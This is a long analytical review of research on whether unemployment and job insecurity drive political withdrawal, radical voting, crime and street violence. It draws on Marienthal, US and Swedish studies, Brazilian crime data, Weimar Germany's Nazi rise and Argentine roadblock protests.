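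Votes hardly changed. The Social Democrats won 80 per cent in 1929 and 79 per cent in 1932, while the Communists went from 3 to 6 per cent. Turnout stayed above 90 per cent, but voting was compulsory. Party meetings had often ended in fist fights when the factory was running, but the worst incident of the 1932 campaign was the destruction of a few posters. Hostility between neighbours may have grown. Villagers sent the authorities 9 anonymous reports of people working while on relief in 1928–29, 3 of them unfounded, and 28 in 1930–31, 21 of them unfounded.

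Jahoda and colleagues sorted a hundred families into four types. The 16 "unbroken" families still made plans and looked for work. The 48 "resigned" families looked after their homes and children but expected nothing from the future. The 11 families "in despair" also kept orderly homes but had stopped trying to improve their situation. The last 25 were "apathetic" and neglected even their homes and children. Poorer families were more likely to be in the last two groups, which the researchers called "broken".

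One man in despair had written 130 job applications in his first year without work and received no replies. He now hoped that everything would collapse, but he spent half the day in bed to save on breakfast and heating, and rarely left the house. His case shows that someone can want an upheaval and still do nothing to bring it about.

Jahoda and colleagues estimated that 23 per cent of all families in Marienthal were unbroken, 70 per cent resigned and 7 per cent broken. They had closely studied the hundred neediest families, which included every broken family in the village, and judged that the rest divided between unbroken and resigned in about the same proportion. But the income figures suggest that families with more money were more likely to be unbroken, so 70 per cent is probably too high.

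The study has other weaknesses. In his foreword to the American edition, written in 1971, Lazarsfeld admitted that the team's sampling was probably never very good. Sixty people had emigrated since 1930, 47 of them under forty, so the researchers missed many of the most energetic villagers. The membership figures begin two years before the factory closed, and the study has no similar village with a working factory for comparison. The library figures are better evidence because they begin in the year of the closure.

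Jahoda and colleagues noted that the calm in Marienthal contradicted what was happening in Germany, and suggested that a shared misfortune had united the village. In 1971 Lazarsfeld suggested that Hitler's movement may also have succeeded partly by taking unemployed men into barracks and keeping them busy with paramilitary training. If so, the people of Marienthal may have withdrawn partly because nobody had yet organised them. The Nazi party had only recently founded a branch there.

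### American surveys and voter turnout

In *Injury to Insult*, the American political scientists Kay Lehman Schlozman and Sidney Verba tried to explain why the unemployed mostly had not joined together to ask the government for help, as Americans in economic difficulty often do. In the spring of 1976 they surveyed the work force of American cities by telephone and deliberately included a large number of people without jobs. The archived dataset, *Social and Political Attitudes of the American Labor Force*, contains 779 working and 566 unemployed respondents. Schlozman and Verba asked people how much hardship they felt, how they explained their unemployment and what they did about it, politically or otherwise.

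Collective action was also lacking during the Depression. Schlozman and Verba analysed a survey from 1939 too, when unemployment was still very high. According to Wikisum's *Schlozman and Verba*, student notes on the resulting article, the unemployed had little class consciousness and tended to regard themselves as middle class.

A single survey can't show how much of the difference between employed and unemployed people comes from unemployment itself. People with little schooling are more likely to lose their jobs and less likely to be active in politics even when employed. The same problem affects simple comparisons of turnout. Hot Air's *America's invisible unemployed* (2011) reports an estimate by the political scientist Michael McDonald that 46 per cent of eligible working Americans voted in 2010, compared with 35 per cent of the unemployed.

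Aytaç, Rau and Stokes combined large datasets with an experiment on unemployed Americans and concluded that unemployment reduces turnout, but less so when the unemployment rate is high. They attribute the reduction to the psychological effects of unemployment, and it seems plausible that people blame themselves less when many others have lost jobs too. Job loss should therefore reduce turnout less during sudden mass unemployment than in ordinary times, although the people of Marienthal withdrew from other political activity when almost everyone was out of work.

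*Economic Discontent as a Mobilizer* (Burden and Wichowsky, 2014) found that higher unemployment in a US county went with higher turnout between 1976 and 2008, contrary to the view that a bad economy keeps American voters at home. Unemployed people were still less likely to vote than employed people, so most of the extra voters were probably people with jobs.

### How long a change of mind lasts

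People who lose their jobs may already differ in their politics from those who keep them. Researchers can deal with much of this problem by following the same people over time and comparing each person's views before and after the job loss. In *Explaining social policy preferences*, Margalit (2013) followed a national sample of Americans for four years, beginning before the 2008 financial crisis, to study whether attitudes to welfare depend more on people's circumstances or on their ideology.

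People who lost a job became more supportive of welfare spending. Right-leaning voters moved further than left-leaning ones, so the two groups' views came closer together. But the change mostly disappeared soon after people found new work. Support for welfare spending among the public as a whole fell during the first four years of the recession.

Barnes and Troeger (2015) help explain the fall in overall support. They found in British panel data that people who feel insecure want more welfare spending, but that a weak economy also makes people worry about the government's deficit, which reduces support for spending. That worry affects everyone, while the effect of insecurity is strongest among those at risk.

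Later research broadly supports the view that losing a job increases demand for protection, but the pattern differs between countries. *COVID-19 Labor Market Protection and Support for the Welfare State* (Zola 2024) found that support for unemployment protection clearly increased among Germans who lost jobs in the pandemic. Sachweh compared three countries after the 2008 crisis and found that demand for welfare was associated with a person's own job loss in Britain and with acquaintances' job losses in Sweden, but found no clear pattern in Germany.

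If people's views return to normal once they find work, the number of people with changed views at any time depends on how many are currently unemployed, not on how many have ever lost a job. A shock that displaced a fifth of the workforce would then change few people's views for long if most of those displaced found work within months. It would matter much more politically if they stayed unemployed for years. Wanting more generous welfare is also a much more moderate response to losing a job than supporting an anti-system party.

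### Layoff notices and the Swedish radical right

Evidence on more radical choices comes from Sweden. The Sweden Democrats, an anti-immigration party of the radical right, had negligible support in 2002 but were the third-largest party in 2014. Swedish employers must notify the public employment service before making larger layoffs, so there are records of where jobs are under threat.

In *Economic Distress and Support for Radical Right Parties*, the political scientist Sirus Dehdari compared layoff notices in Sweden with local election results. Each notice to a low-skilled, native-born worker added an average of 0.17 to 0.45 votes for the Sweden Democrats. If 1,000 such workers received notice in a town with 20,000 voters, the party would gain 170 to 450 votes, or roughly one to two percentage points. The effect was stronger in areas with many low-skilled immigrants and weaker in areas with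 many high-skilled ones. Dehdari takes this as a sign that threatened workers feared competition for jobs.

These results are for areas, so they don't show who cast the extra votes. If only workers who received notice switched to the Sweden Democrats, nearly half of them would have had to do so to produce the upper estimate. It seems more likely that some of the votes came from relatives, or from colleagues who wondered whether they would be laid off next.

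*Economic Losers and Political Winners*, by Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, links the rise of the Sweden Democrats to two events. Reforms between 2006 and 2011 widened the income gap between people in steady work and everyone else. The financial crisis then doubled the risk of job loss for "vulnerable" workers compared with "secure" ones, according to an earlier abstract of the research in Marginal Revolution's *The rise of the Swedish Democrats* (2018). Both groups that lost out were over-represented among the Sweden Democrats' politicians and under-represented among those of all the other parties. The party also did better in places where the losses were larger. Dal Bó and colleagues call the link to these events descriptive, so it doesn't prove that the events caused the party's rise.

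### Whether fear matters more than unemployment

Many of these vulnerable workers still had jobs, so the fear of losing a job or status may change politics more than unemployment does.

Dehdari's survey evidence gives some support to the idea that fear of unemployment pushes people towards the radical right. Low-skilled Swedes who thought they were likely to become unemployed were more likely to vote for the radical-right Sweden Democrats. Among high-skilled Swedes the relationship was reversed, so fear alone doesn't push everyone that way. The link between expecting unemployment and voting for the party could also arise because people who already support it are more pessimistic about their prospects.

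*Understanding the role of immigration and economic factors* (2025), an essay by Dehdari for the research organisation Equitable Growth, describes a study based on Swedish administrative records. When immigrants became more visible in an occupation, opposition to immigration grew if the occupation was insecure, such as office or customer-service clerk, and fell if it was secure, such as manager. Dehdari distinguishes the "trigger" of a political change, which may be the threat of unemployment, from the "channel", which may be the belief that immigrants are to blame. The same threat could therefore have a different effect where people blame someone else, or nobody.

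*Does Job Insecurity Shape Policy Preferences?*, a Journal of Politics paper by the political scientist Mallory Compton and a co-author, reports an experiment that prompted people to think about labour-market risk. The participants felt less secure afterwards, but were no more supportive of generous unemployment insurance, longer payments or looser eligibility rules. A survey prompt is much weaker, though, than months of rumours about a closure. According to Library Journal's *American Insecurity*, the political scientist Adam Seth Levine goes further and argues that talk of economic insecurity can discourage people from acting, because it reminds them how little money and time they have.

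None of these studies uses the same political outcome to directly compare people who lost their jobs, people who feared losing them and people who felt safe. Margalit studied welfare attitudes and Dehdari studied votes, and a layoff notice combines the threat of unemployment with unemployment itself. The claim that fear of losing a job affects each person's politics more than losing it therefore remains unproven. The effect of losing status is even harder to isolate, because a worker who loses a job usually loses income too.

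Fear can still matter more in total, because it affects more people and they are more likely to vote. In an invented example, 10,000 people in a region lose their jobs and another 30,000 fear that they will. Job loss makes a voter 10 percentage points more likely to choose a radical party, and fear makes a voter 5 points more likely. With McDonald's turnout figures of 35 and 46 per cent, the party gains 350 votes from the unemployed and 690 from the fearful.

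### Layoffs and crime in Brazil

Surveys and election results provide little evidence about violence. The best evidence on whether losing a job makes people more violent is about ordinary crime, which differs from political violence but probably responds to some of the same pressures.

Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio (2022), in *The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil*, linked employment records for Brazilian men to criminal court cases between 2009 and 2017. They focused on mass layoffs, because an employer cutting many jobs at once is less likely to be picking out troublemakers. They counted a mass layoff as a firm with at least 15 workers dismissing a third or more of them within a year. They matched each laid-off man with one of the same age, pay level, length of service, industry and state who kept his job that year. Their main estimates use 16.3 million yearly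 observations.

Job loss raised the yearly probability of prosecution by 23 per cent, or 0.12 percentage points from a base of 0.52 per cent, and the increase lasted at least four years. Prosecutions for crimes with an economic motive rose by 43 per cent and those for violent crimes by 17 per cent. Sons who lived with displaced workers were also 18 per cent more likely to be prosecuted.

Unemployment insurance reduced prosecutions of laid-off workers while it lasted. Workers could claim it again only if at least 16 months had passed since the layoff behind their previous claim. Britto and colleagues compared about 271,000 workers who were laid off within 60 days before or after reaching this limit. Those who just qualified were 21 per cent less likely to be prosecuted in the first six months than those who just missed out, enough to cancel the effect of the layoff. The estimate is fairly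 uncertain (p = 0.083), though it is larger and more certain for workers under 30. The reduction disappeared as soon as the payments ended. In a separate comparison, arrests of people caught in the act rose by 36 per cent after insurance ran out.

Workers who qualified for insurance committed less crime, even though they spent longer out of work and so had more free time. This counts against the idea that idleness itself causes trouble, and against the prediction in the first section that a public job should calm a region more than a cheque of the same value. Britto and colleagues think shortage of cash and psychological stress are the main causes. Their result may not hold everywhere, since earlier research in Denmark found no effect of unemployment insurance on crime.

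### Why a small average effect can hide a few violent people

The 17 per cent rise in violent crime among displaced Brazilian men starts from a very low base. Out of 10,000 such men, about 15 would have been prosecuted for a violent crime in a given year even if they had kept their jobs, and job loss added two or three more. Many court records omit the defendant's name, and allowing for this would roughly double both numbers, still leaving more than 99 per cent of the men without such a prosecution.

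The effect also varied widely between people. Britto and colleagues predicted a 7 per cent increase in crime for the tenth of workers least affected and a 68 per cent increase for the tenth most affected. Young men and workers who had held their jobs only briefly responded most strongly. Education, earnings and the local murder rate made little difference.

Violence can increase even if the average person becomes more passive. Suppose that people's inclination to political violence follows a bell curve, and that only those more than three standard deviations above the average act on it, or about 13.5 people in every 10,000. Now suppose that job loss lowers the average by a tenth of a standard deviation, because most people withdraw, but also increases the standard deviation by a tenth. The number above the original threshold rises to about 24 in 10,000. A researcher who measured only the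 average would miss this increase and conclude that unemployment had made people more peaceful.

Surveys are poor at finding the few unemployed people who turn to political violence. If one in 1,000 did, a sample of 566, the number in Schlozman and Verba's survey, would have a 57 per cent chance of including none of them, and anyone it did include might not admit it. The resignation in Marienthal is therefore compatible with violence elsewhere. An armed group that wants 50 recruits from a city with 10,000 newly unemployed men needs only one in 200 of them.

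## Germany, 1929 to 1933: votes and street fighting

Germany is the case most people think of when they connect mass unemployment with political violence. The people who voted for the Nazis, the people who fought in the streets and the people who made Hitler chancellor were mostly different people. Unemployed voters turned mainly to the Communists, and the Nazis did best among people who were losing income but still had work. Many of the street fighters on both sides were unemployed. President Paul von Hindenburg and a few conservative politicians made Hitler chancellor after the Nazi vote had started to fall.

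The table shows election results for the Reichstag (the national parliament) and each year's average unemployment rate, again as a share of wage and salary earners.

| Election | Unemployment that year (%) | Nazi vote (%) | Communist vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 6.3 | 2.6 | 10.6 |
| September 1930 | 14.0 | 18.3 | 13.1 |
| July 1932 | 29.9 | 37.3 | 14.6 |
| November 1932 | 29.9 | 33.1 | 16.9 |
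| March 1933 | 25.9 | 43.9 | 12.3 |

Geary's *Who Voted for the Nazis?* gives the Nazi figures up to July 1932, and Kireev's *Weimar Germany. Legislative Election 1932 (July)* gives the Communist figure for that month. The Nazis' first breakthrough came in 1930, when unemployment was less than half its later peak. The last election was not free, because Hitler was already chancellor and his supporters were attacking and arresting opponents.

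### Who voted for the Nazis

*Arbeitslosigkeit und Nationalsozialismus* (1983), by the political scientist Jürgen Falter and colleagues, found that the Nazi party was stronger, and gained more votes, in districts where unemployment was below average. The places with the highest unemployment were mostly industrial cities, where the Social Democrats and Communists had long been strong. Falter noted in *Unemployment and the Radicalisation of the German Electorate 1928–1933* (1986) that many people at the time assumed unemployment had caused the growth in the Nazi vote, because the two had risen together.

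Neither pattern shows how unemployed people themselves voted, which is the ecological inference problem again. Germany had a secret ballot and no opinion polls, so King, Rosen and colleagues (2008), in *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*, tried to estimate their vote from local totals. They combined results for six elections between 1924 and 1933 with the 1933 census, after merging Germany's 1,248 electoral districts into 681 areas with fairly stable boundaries. They divided voters into the self-employed, blue-collar workers, white-collar workers, the unemployed, and a combined group of domestic employees and people who helped in a family business or farm.

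Their method uses two kinds of information. One is arithmetic. Suppose that 700 of an area's 1,000 voters chose the Nazis and 400 of the 1,000 were self-employed. The other groups could have supplied at most 600 Nazi votes, so at least 100 of the self-employed must have voted Nazi. These limits are narrow in some areas and useless in others. For Germany as a whole they rule out nothing, because the Nazis won 31 per cent of eligible voters in July 1932 and the unemployed were 18 per cent, so all of the unemployed could have voted Nazi, or none. (Shares of eligible voters are lower than the shares in the table, which leave out people who stayed at home.)

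The other kind of information is statistical. If the Nazi vote tended to be higher in areas with more shopkeepers, shopkeepers may have been more likely to vote Nazi. King and colleagues looked for such patterns but allowed only estimates within each area's arithmetical limits. They also analysed six types of area separately, defined by religion and unemployment level, so they did not have to assume that a jobless Catholic in Cologne voted like a jobless Protestant in Pomerania.

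King and colleagues found that most groups moved towards the Nazis about as much as the country as a whole. The unemployed moved less. When they turned against the government, they went mainly to the Communists and, in Protestant areas, also to the Social Democrats. The self-employed supported the Nazis far more than average in most places, as did domestic employees and family helpers in Protestant areas. The study calls these groups the "working poor". Blue-collar workers who still had jobs were close to the average.

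King and colleagues explain the difference by what each party offered. The Communists had policies for the unemployed, while the Nazis promoted private property and enterprise. A shopkeeper whose customers had no money was unlikely to become unemployed, but he could lose much of his income. Unemployment benefits did not help him, and he had good reason to fear a party that wanted to expropriate businesses. The Nazis promised cheap credit, public investment and protection from big companies.

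Religion mattered as much as occupation. In Catholic areas, the Centre Party and its Bavarian sister party had the support of the clergy and links to local welfare programmes. According to the University of Oregon's *Who Became a National Socialist?*, 42 per cent of Catholics voted for one of these two parties in July 1932. Nazi farm policy also suited the Catholic south and west badly, because the party wanted each farm to pass undivided to a single heir, while families there could live on small plots and were used to dividing their land.

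The estimates for particular groups are less reliable than the overall pattern. For each type of area, King and colleagues had to estimate 30 unknown numbers from 11 known totals per area, which cannot be done without assumptions. They estimate that just over 90 per cent of the self-employed in Protestant areas with high unemployment voted Nazi in July 1932, which seems too high for such a large group. In Catholic areas with high unemployment, the self-employed appear instead to have strongly supported the Social Democrats and the Centre Party. King and colleagues could not explain this and acknowledge that it may count against their theory. They also had to use occupational data from 1933 for every election back to 1924.

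A separate analysis of how voters switched parties between 1930 and July 1932 supports the same conclusion. In Protestant areas, about half of those who had abstained or backed a small party in 1930 now voted Nazi. No more than 6 per cent of 1930 Communist voters did so in any type of area. There is therefore little support for the popular idea that desperate workers drifted from one extreme to the other.

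Falter puts more weight on the breadth of the Nazi vote. His 1986 study of workers' votes, *Die Anfälligkeit von Arbeitern gegenüber der NSDAP bei den Reichstagswahlen 1928-1933*, rejected the view that the Nazis were only a middle-class party and found that they won voters from every class after 1928. King and colleagues don't dispute this, but point out that most parties that grow quickly gain from nearly every group, so breadth can't explain what was unusual about Germany. Some unemployed people certainly voted for Hitler, but even if they had done so at the national rate, they would have supplied only 18 per cent of his votes, and at half that rate only 9 per cent.

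If this is right, mass unemployment helped the Nazis mostly through its effects on people who were not unemployed themselves, such as the shopkeeper with fewer customers or the employer who feared the Communists. Showing that lost income led people to vote Nazi requires a different kind of evidence.

### The failure of the Danatbank

In July 1931 the Danatbank, the second-largest bank in Germany, collapsed. It had lent a sum equal to 80 per cent of its capital to the textile company Nordwolle, which hid its losses in a Dutch shell company and then went bankrupt. The collapse set off a run on other banks, and the government closed the banks for three weeks.

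*Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, 2022) used the collapse of Danatbank as a natural experiment. German companies usually relied on a single main bank for loans, so the damage to each company depended on which bank it used. Doerr and colleagues identified main banks from a 1929 handbook of 5,610 joint-stock companies by checking which banks paid out each company's dividends, normally the main bank's job. They counted a city as exposed if it had a Danatbank branch or if companies tied to the bank owned an unusually large share of local business assets. Of their 209 cities, 46 per cent were exposed.

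The comparison is fair only if exposed cities were not already worse off. They were larger, which Doerr and colleagues allowed for, but their unemployment was no higher in 1930 and had not grown faster before the collapse. The Danatbank's corporate customers had no more debt than those of the other large banks. In every election through 1930, Nazi support followed the same trend in exposed and unexposed cities.

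Exposed cities fared worse than others after the collapse. Between 1928 and 1934 incomes fell by 14 per cent in the average city, and by 7.8 percentage points more in exposed cities than in others. Companies tied to the bank cut their total wages by over 20 percentage points more than similar companies without such ties. Between 1931 and 1932 unemployment rose by 5.4 points more in exposed cities. The Nazi vote rose by an average of 17 points between September 1930 and July 1932, and by up to 2.9 points more in exposed cities than in others, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 4.5.

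Dresdner Bank, another of the four largest banks, failed in the same crisis. The next table compares the effects of the two failures, in percentage points. Its income figures are slightly smaller than the one above because they don't adjust for differences between provinces.

| Outcome in exposed cities | Danatbank | Dresdner Bank |
|---|---|---|
| City income, 1928–1934 | −6.5 | −6.9 |
| Nazi vote, all cities | +2.9 | −0.1 |
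| Nazi vote, no votes for antisemitic parties before 1914 | +1.9 | +0.3 |
| Nazi vote, some votes for antisemitic parties before 1914 | +6.2 | −1.7 |
| Nazi vote, no earlier pogrom | +1.8 | +0.1 |
| Nazi vote, earlier pogrom | +5.1 | 0.0 |

The failures of the Danatbank and Dresdner Bank did almost the same economic damage, but only the Danatbank's was followed by extra Nazi votes. Doerr and colleagues attribute the difference to Nazi propaganda about Jakob Goldschmidt, the Jewish banker who ran the Danatbank. Nazi newspapers blamed him for the crisis and accused him of profiting from it, and the mainstream press also wrote about him far more than about other bankers. Dresdner Bank had Jews in senior positions too, but few newspapers mentioned them. The Danatbank's failure had about three times as much effect on the Nazi vote in cities where antisemitic parties had won votes before 1914 as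 it did elsewhere. Without the bank's failure, a history of antisemitism generally did not bring the Nazis larger gains.

This is stronger evidence that blame matters, as well as the size of a loss, than the comparisons between countries. In Dehdari's terms, lost income was the trigger and a story about who had caused the loss was the channel.

Only 44 cities in the study had recorded votes for antisemitic parties, so the estimate of about 6 points rests on a small group. Doerr and colleagues calculate that falling incomes account for only about a tenth of the Danatbank's effect on votes, but they had no income figures for the years between 1928 and 1934, which would lead them to understate the role of income. The comparison with Dresdner Bank doesn't depend on income figures.

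The effect also explains little of the Nazi surge. Adding 2.9 points in 46 per cent of the cities accounts for only about 1.3 points of the average rise of 17. But a comparison between cities can't detect an effect that was the same everywhere, and people in every city could read about the banking crisis. The results also don't cover the countryside, where the Nazis won many of their votes.

Persecution of Jews under Nazi rule was also greater in exposed cities, on a measure that combined attacks on synagogues in 1938, deportations and letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*.

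### Who fought in the streets

All the main political camps had uniformed organisations to guard meetings and confront opponents. The Social Democrats had the Reichsbanner, the Communists had the Red Front Fighters' League, and the Nazis had the Sturmabteilung (SA), or storm troopers.

The SA grew from a few hundred men in Munich in 1921 to more than 250,000 across Germany by 1932 (Haass, De Juan and colleagues, 2024, *Parliamentary representation and right-wing violence*). Most SA men were workers with little education, unlike the typical Nazi voter and members of the Nazi party, who were mostly middle class. Many were unemployed or homeless, and some lived in SA hostels. The Communist party was also made up largely of unemployed people by 1932.

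Many of the street fighters were unemployed, but they made up a small share of Germany's roughly six million unemployed. Even if every SA man had been out of work, the SA would have recruited only about one unemployed person in 24. Most of the others could have been as passive as the people of Marienthal.

Reichardt's *Violence and Community* studies how Sturm 33, an SA unit in Berlin, attracted and kept its members. The unit had about 300 men and operated in a working-class part of the Charlottenburg district. Reichardt used personnel files, court records and 123 letters from imprisoned members to their comrades. Unemployment and a loss of social standing were common among both ordinary members and junior leaders.

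The men met every day in the same tavern, where they found company and a leader who took an interest in them. Reichardt describes the unit as a kind of substitute family. This was partly deliberate, since in 1927 the head of the SA had ordered units to be made up of friends, workmates and sports companions who lived near one another. In Tilly's terms, these are dense ties between people who share an identity. A man who loses his job may lose touch with his workmates, but he also has more time to spend at a tavern in his own street.

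Violence also helped the unit grow. Between November 1930 and February 1931 its men fired into a dance held by a Communist sports club, stabbed two members of the Reichsbanner and killed two other men. The trials led to hundreds of newspaper articles, and recruits followed. One member wrote proudly to his leader that the unit had become popular. Joseph Goebbels, who led the Nazi party in Berlin, had also used brawls since the 1920s to get publicity for a small party.

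Sturm 33 was set up in the spring of 1928, before the slump. Unemployed men who joined later entered a group that already had officers, a meeting place and enemies, so job losses enlarged it but did not create it. The unit had settled in a neighbourhood with strong Communist support, which made clashes almost certain.

Communist violence often began with the defence of such neighbourhoods. Eve Rosenhaft's research on Berlin, which Schumann summarises in *Political Violence in the Weimar Republic, 1918–1933*, found that ordinary Communists fought mainly to keep the Nazis out of their territory and that party headquarters could only partly control them. Schumann thinks her account makes them look too heroic.

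### The summer of 1932

According to a newspaper count based on official sources and press reports, political clashes killed 457 people and injured 1,154 between the start of 1923 and July 1931, or about one death a week. Far Outliers' *Political Violence in Germany, 1932* (2024) quotes the figures from a history by Frank McDonough, who thinks the idea that Germany was close to civil war after 1929 is greatly exaggerated.

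The violence was much worse in the summer of 1932. The government had banned the SA in April, but a new chancellor, the conservative Franz von Papen, lifted the ban in June, shortly before a national election. On 17 July thousands of SA men marched through Altona, a working-class town next to Hamburg where many Communists lived. Haass and colleagues give 12 dead and 54 injured, while later accounts usually give 18 dead, most of them local people shot by the police. *A Bloody Conclusion to the Election Campaign*, from German History in Documents and Images, reports another 12 deaths on election day alone. The violence did not keep people from voting, as turnout was above 84 per cent, higher than at any earlier Reichstag election.

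Unemployment can't explain the timing of this wave. Registered unemployment had fallen a little since the winter, as it did every year. The end of the ban and the election campaign are more likely causes, but they came so close together that it is hard to say which mattered more.

Haass and colleagues collected Prussian police reports on 3,003 political clashes between July 1932 and March 1933 to study whether winning a seat in parliament made the Nazis more or less violent. Each party submitted a ranked list of candidates in each electoral district and won one seat for every 60,000 votes. In the district of Düsseldorf East, the Nazis received 399,749 votes, which gave seats to the first six candidates on their list. The exact cutoff was largely a matter of luck, so the home towns of candidates just above and just below it should have been similar in other ways.

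About 21 per cent of the towns had at least one clash between the SA and left-wing groups in the six weeks after the election. Among the half of the towns closest to the cutoff, electing a Nazi raised the probability of a clash by 27 percentage points, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 51. There was no such difference before the election.

Winning seats led to more violence, and Haass and colleagues suggest this was because the new members of parliament had no power. On 13 August Hindenburg offered Hitler a place in the government but refused to make him chancellor. Clashes had been declining since election day but then became more frequent again, and the increase was somewhat steeper in towns with an elected Nazi. When the SA asked its units about morale in September, those in areas with many elected Nazis were more likely to report that they saw no political route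 to power, and also more likely to report gaining members. This suggests that they had both a stronger motive for violence and more men.

These explanations are tentative, because only 26 of the morale reports could be matched to an area. It is also unclear who started the extra fights. The probability of an SA attack rose by 23 percentage points and of a Communist attack by 16, a gap too small to rule out that Communists also sought out successful Nazis. But there is no obvious reason for unemployment to differ between the home towns of the sixth and seventh names on a list, so politics seems to have had a large influence on when and where the fighting happened, even if unemployment may have provided the fighters.

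### Did the violence threaten the state?

Street violence could have brought down the republic by defeating its police and army, or by convincing people that the republic could no longer keep order.

Schumann argues that street violence never came close to defeating the state's forces. Between 1919 and 1921, armed groups had fought something like a civil war in parts of Germany. Later clashes were usually short, involved a few dozen people at most and caused few casualties. The groups wanted to control the streets and intimidate their rivals rather than kill as many of them as possible. Schumann concludes that the state could have controlled this violence even in 1932, and that the Communists were never a serious threat to it. He studied a single province, which his publisher, Berghahn Books, describes as socially diverse, and the fighting in Berlin and Hamburg may have been more dangerous.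 Still, no group captured a city or defeated the army in these years.

In his view the fear of civil war did more damage than the fighting. The Nazis and other right-wing groups claimed that the Communists were preparing an uprising, and used each clash as an argument for replacing democracy with an authoritarian government. Haass and colleagues add that Hitler expected continuing disorder to make the government look incapable.

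Three days after the deaths in Altona, Papen removed Prussia's Social Democratic-led government on the grounds that it could not keep order, and took control of the largest police force in the country. In December an army study concluded that the armed forces could not deal with simultaneous Nazi and Communist uprisings while also guarding the borders. This is some evidence against Schumann, since officers took the danger seriously. But the study was about possible uprisings, not the street fighting already under way, and its immediate effect was to help end Papen's time as chancellor.

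### How Hitler became chancellor

After the election of July 1932, the Nazis and the Communists together held more than half the seats in the Reichstag. They would not govern together, but no moderate government could win a majority against both. Unemployed people who voted Communist therefore helped to paralyse parliament, although most of them opposed Hitler. Chancellors had already been relying on emergency decrees signed by President Hindenburg, and the deadlock gave him and the people around him even more power.

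The Nazis lost about two million votes in another election in November, but the deadlock continued. King and colleagues estimate that most of these voters stayed at home. General Kurt von Schleicher became chancellor in December and failed to find a majority. Papen, who wanted to return to power, began talks with Hitler in January. They agreed on a cabinet with Hitler as chancellor, Papen as his deputy, and conservatives in most of the posts. Papen and several others then persuaded Hindenburg, who had refused to make Hitler chancellor in August, to appoint him. Hitler took office on 30 January 1933.

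The conservatives needed Hitler because they had few voters of their own. Their main party, the German National People's Party, had won only 5.9 per cent in July. They also thought they could control him, and his recent losses probably made that seem easier. Historians used to describe them as an "alliance of elites" dating back to the German Empire. According to Reviews in History's *The German Right in the Weimar Republic*, newer research places more emphasis on their divisions.

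*Wer wählte Hitler und warum?*, a 1988 lecture, argues that votes still mattered, because these groups would not have pressed Hindenburg to appoint Hitler if he had not led the strongest party. The slump had made Hitler a possible chancellor, but nobody had to choose him. The Nazi vote was falling and the economy was close to its lowest point, so Hindenburg might have avoided the appointment by waiting a few more months.

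Hitler's appointment broke no rule, since he led the largest party in parliament. The regime changed over the following weeks. Hermann Göring, one of the other two Nazis in the cabinet, took charge of the Prussian police, which Papen had seized the previous summer, and enrolled SA men as auxiliary officers. After a fire destroyed the Reichstag building in February, Hindenburg signed a decree suspending basic civil rights, and the police arrested thousands of Communists. Even then, the Nazis won only 43.9 per cent of the vote in the March election. On 23 March the Reichstag gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws without it. The Communist members were under arrest or in hiding, SA men were in the chamber, and only the Social Democrats voted against.

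## Argentina and Indonesia: protests and the fall of governments

In Argentina, protests and looting helped force an elected president from office in December 2001, but the constitution survived. In Indonesia, riots and protests in May 1998 helped end a dictatorship that had lasted more than thirty years. South Korea went through the same Asian financial crisis as Indonesia, but its opposition took power through a scheduled election.

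| Country | Fall in output, worst year | Open unemployment (%) | Rise in consumer prices | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 11% (2002) | 12.4 (October 1998) to 21.5 (May 2002) | About 40% (2002) | Looting and protests, resignation of the president, constitution intact |
| Indonesia | 13% (1998) | 4.7 (1997) to 5.5 (1998) | About 78% (1998) | Riots, end of the dictatorship |
| South Korea | 5% (1998) | 2.6 (1997) to 7.0 (1998) | About 8% (1998) | Strikes, a new president by election |

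Open unemployment, the kind that the official rate counts, rose least in Indonesia, the only one of the three countries where the regime changed.

### Roadblocks in the oil towns

Argentina privatised its state oil company, YPF, in the early 1990s. YPF's workforce fell from about 52,000 in 1991 to 13,500 in 1992 and 7,000 in 1996, according to Morina and Velásquez. In Cutral Có and Plaza Huincul, neighbouring Patagonian towns together home to about 45,000 people, YPF cut its staff from 4,200 to 600 in less than a year. The towns lost more than wages, because YPF had also built their hospital, cinema and sports centre and repaired its workers' houses. *When everyday life, routine politics, and protest meet*, by the sociologist Auyero (2004), reconstructs what happened next from interviews, archives and a protester's diary.

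The main protest came more than three years after the privatisation law. On 20 June 1996 local radio reported that the provincial government had cancelled a deal with a Canadian company to build a fertiliser plant, which would have created 50 permanent jobs at most. Residents blocked every road into the towns for a week. A federal judge arrived with 200 gendarmes (militarised police), who cleared the first barricade with tear gas and rubber bullets and then faced about 20,000 people. The judge withdrew from the case and the gendarmes left. The governor came to Cutral Có and signed an agreement in which he promised public works, food, and gas and electricity for about 2,500 families whose supply had been cut off. He also agreed not to punish the protesters.

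Local politicians had helped start the protest. A former mayor was feuding with the governor and the current mayor, who belonged to the same party. The current mayor said his rival had bought the support of local radio stations, which called people to the road. He admitted to having paid one of the stations himself. Taxis took people to the barricades for free, and someone supplied tyres, food and firewood. Some people told Auyero that the former mayor also paid young picketers 50 dollars a night, but there was no firm evidence of this.

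This fits mobilisation theory well, since the grievance was several years old and the money and transport were new. But the 20,000 protesters were nearly half the population, and it seems unlikely that one politician could have bought so many. Laura Padilla, who signed the agreement for the protesters, was a divorced mother of three who taught a few private pupils. She had never joined a protest before, and went because what she heard on the radio seemed to describe her own life.

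Residents blocked the roads again in April 1997, and police shot dead Teresa Rodríguez, a 24-year-old domestic worker. The next month, roadblocks in the northern province of Jujuy lasted 12 days and led the provincial cabinet to resign. Tartagal and Mosconi, two northern towns that had also depended on YPF, had four mass uprisings between May 1997 and June 2001, according to *Repensando los orígenes del movimiento piquetero* (2011). The conflict in Cutral Có was much shorter, despite similar layoffs by the same employer, because the authorities there soon won over much of the protest movement.

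### A work programme that helped the unemployed to organise

In 1996 the national government launched Plan Trabajar, which paid unemployed people to work on small public projects. *Social Policy and Collective Action* (Garay 2007) argued that the programme unintentionally helped the unemployed to organise. The programme had far fewer places than applicants and covered only about 8 per cent of the unemployed. The rules for choosing participants and renewing their contracts were unclear, so people who missed out had reason to think that pressure would help. Garay also noted that community associations could run the projects, which gave neighbourhood groups a reason to form and something to offer their members.

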